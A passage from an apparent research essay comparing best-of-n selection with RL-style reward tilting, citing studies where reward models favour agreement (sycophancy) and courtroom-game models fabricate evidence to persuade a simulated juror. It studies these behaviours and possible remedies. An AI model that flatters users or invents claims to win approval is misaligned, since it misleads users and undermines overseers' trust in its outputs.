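| Best-of-4 | 0.47 | 15% |
| Tilt, λ = 1.64 | 0.47 | 52% |
| Best-of-28 | 1.52 | 51% |
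| Tilt, λ = 1 | 1.88 | 75% |

At the same KL divergence, best-of-4 greatly reduces sycophancy while the tilt slightly increases it. With λ = 2.19, which matches best-of-4's average score, the tilt still produces sycophantic responses 48% of the time. As with Chan's faulty sentence, a few very high scores distort the tilt, and they also distort best-of-n once n is large enough.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement with the user, which caused sycophancy to drift in every configuration they considered. They also worked out the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. This change is a penalty for agreement, similar in spirit to the penalty Wei and colleagues used for unacceptable strategies.

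None of these studies compares trained models with best-of-n at equal persuasiveness or equal KL divergence. Sharma and colleagues come closest, because they used the same reward model for both methods, but they didn't match the methods' KL divergence. Differences between the experiments may help explain why the fabrication in Wei and colleagues' courtroom looks far worse than the small loss of accuracy under best-of-12. Inventing evidence could earn the courtroom models more reward, they faced a simulated juror, and training may have moved them much further from where they started. These studies therefore don't test Dalrymple's claim that filtering preserves truth better than RL at the same level of approval.

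### Whether false claims persuade better

Best-of-n selects for falsehood wherever false outputs tend to score higher than true outputs for the same prompt. Wei and colleagues looked for this pattern in 8,800 courtroom games. After adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt, they found that misrepresentation, false information and direct pressure to believe something were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability of conviction. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with higher probabilities.

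If the same pattern holds among a model's ordinary outputs, best-of-n would select fabricated evidence without any training. But many of these games weren't ordinary outputs, because 42 of the 44 prompts told the model to use one particular strategy. The other two were a basic prompt and one that listed all the strategies. One game for each combination of 44 prompts, two models and 100 cases gives exactly 8,800 games, which suggests about 95% of them had a prescribed strategy. The correlation among repeated samples from a single prompt could be weaker or stronger.

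The correlation also doesn't show that false claims are persuasive because they are false. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, this raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict greater persuasion after they adjusted for the total number of claims.

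The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the study, warns in *How do AI models persuade?* against concluding that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones. It suggests that a model that makes many claims may run out of reliable facts and start adding weaker claims, which would lower its accuracy as a side effect.

This could also explain some of the fabrication in the courtroom. The prompt asked for three arguments of about 500 words each, and the model had only a fixed list of evidence to use. The juror couldn't see the list, so an invented item could be as persuasive as a real one.

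Best-of-n lowers accuracy whether false claims cause persuasion or only accompany it, but the right remedy depends on which is true. If models invent claims because they run out of facts, a search tool or a larger body of evidence could weaken the link between persuasiveness and falsehood under both methods. If judges find invented claims more convincing, more facts won't be enough, and developers will have to change the score or let judges check the claims, as verified quotations did in Khan and colleagues' debates.
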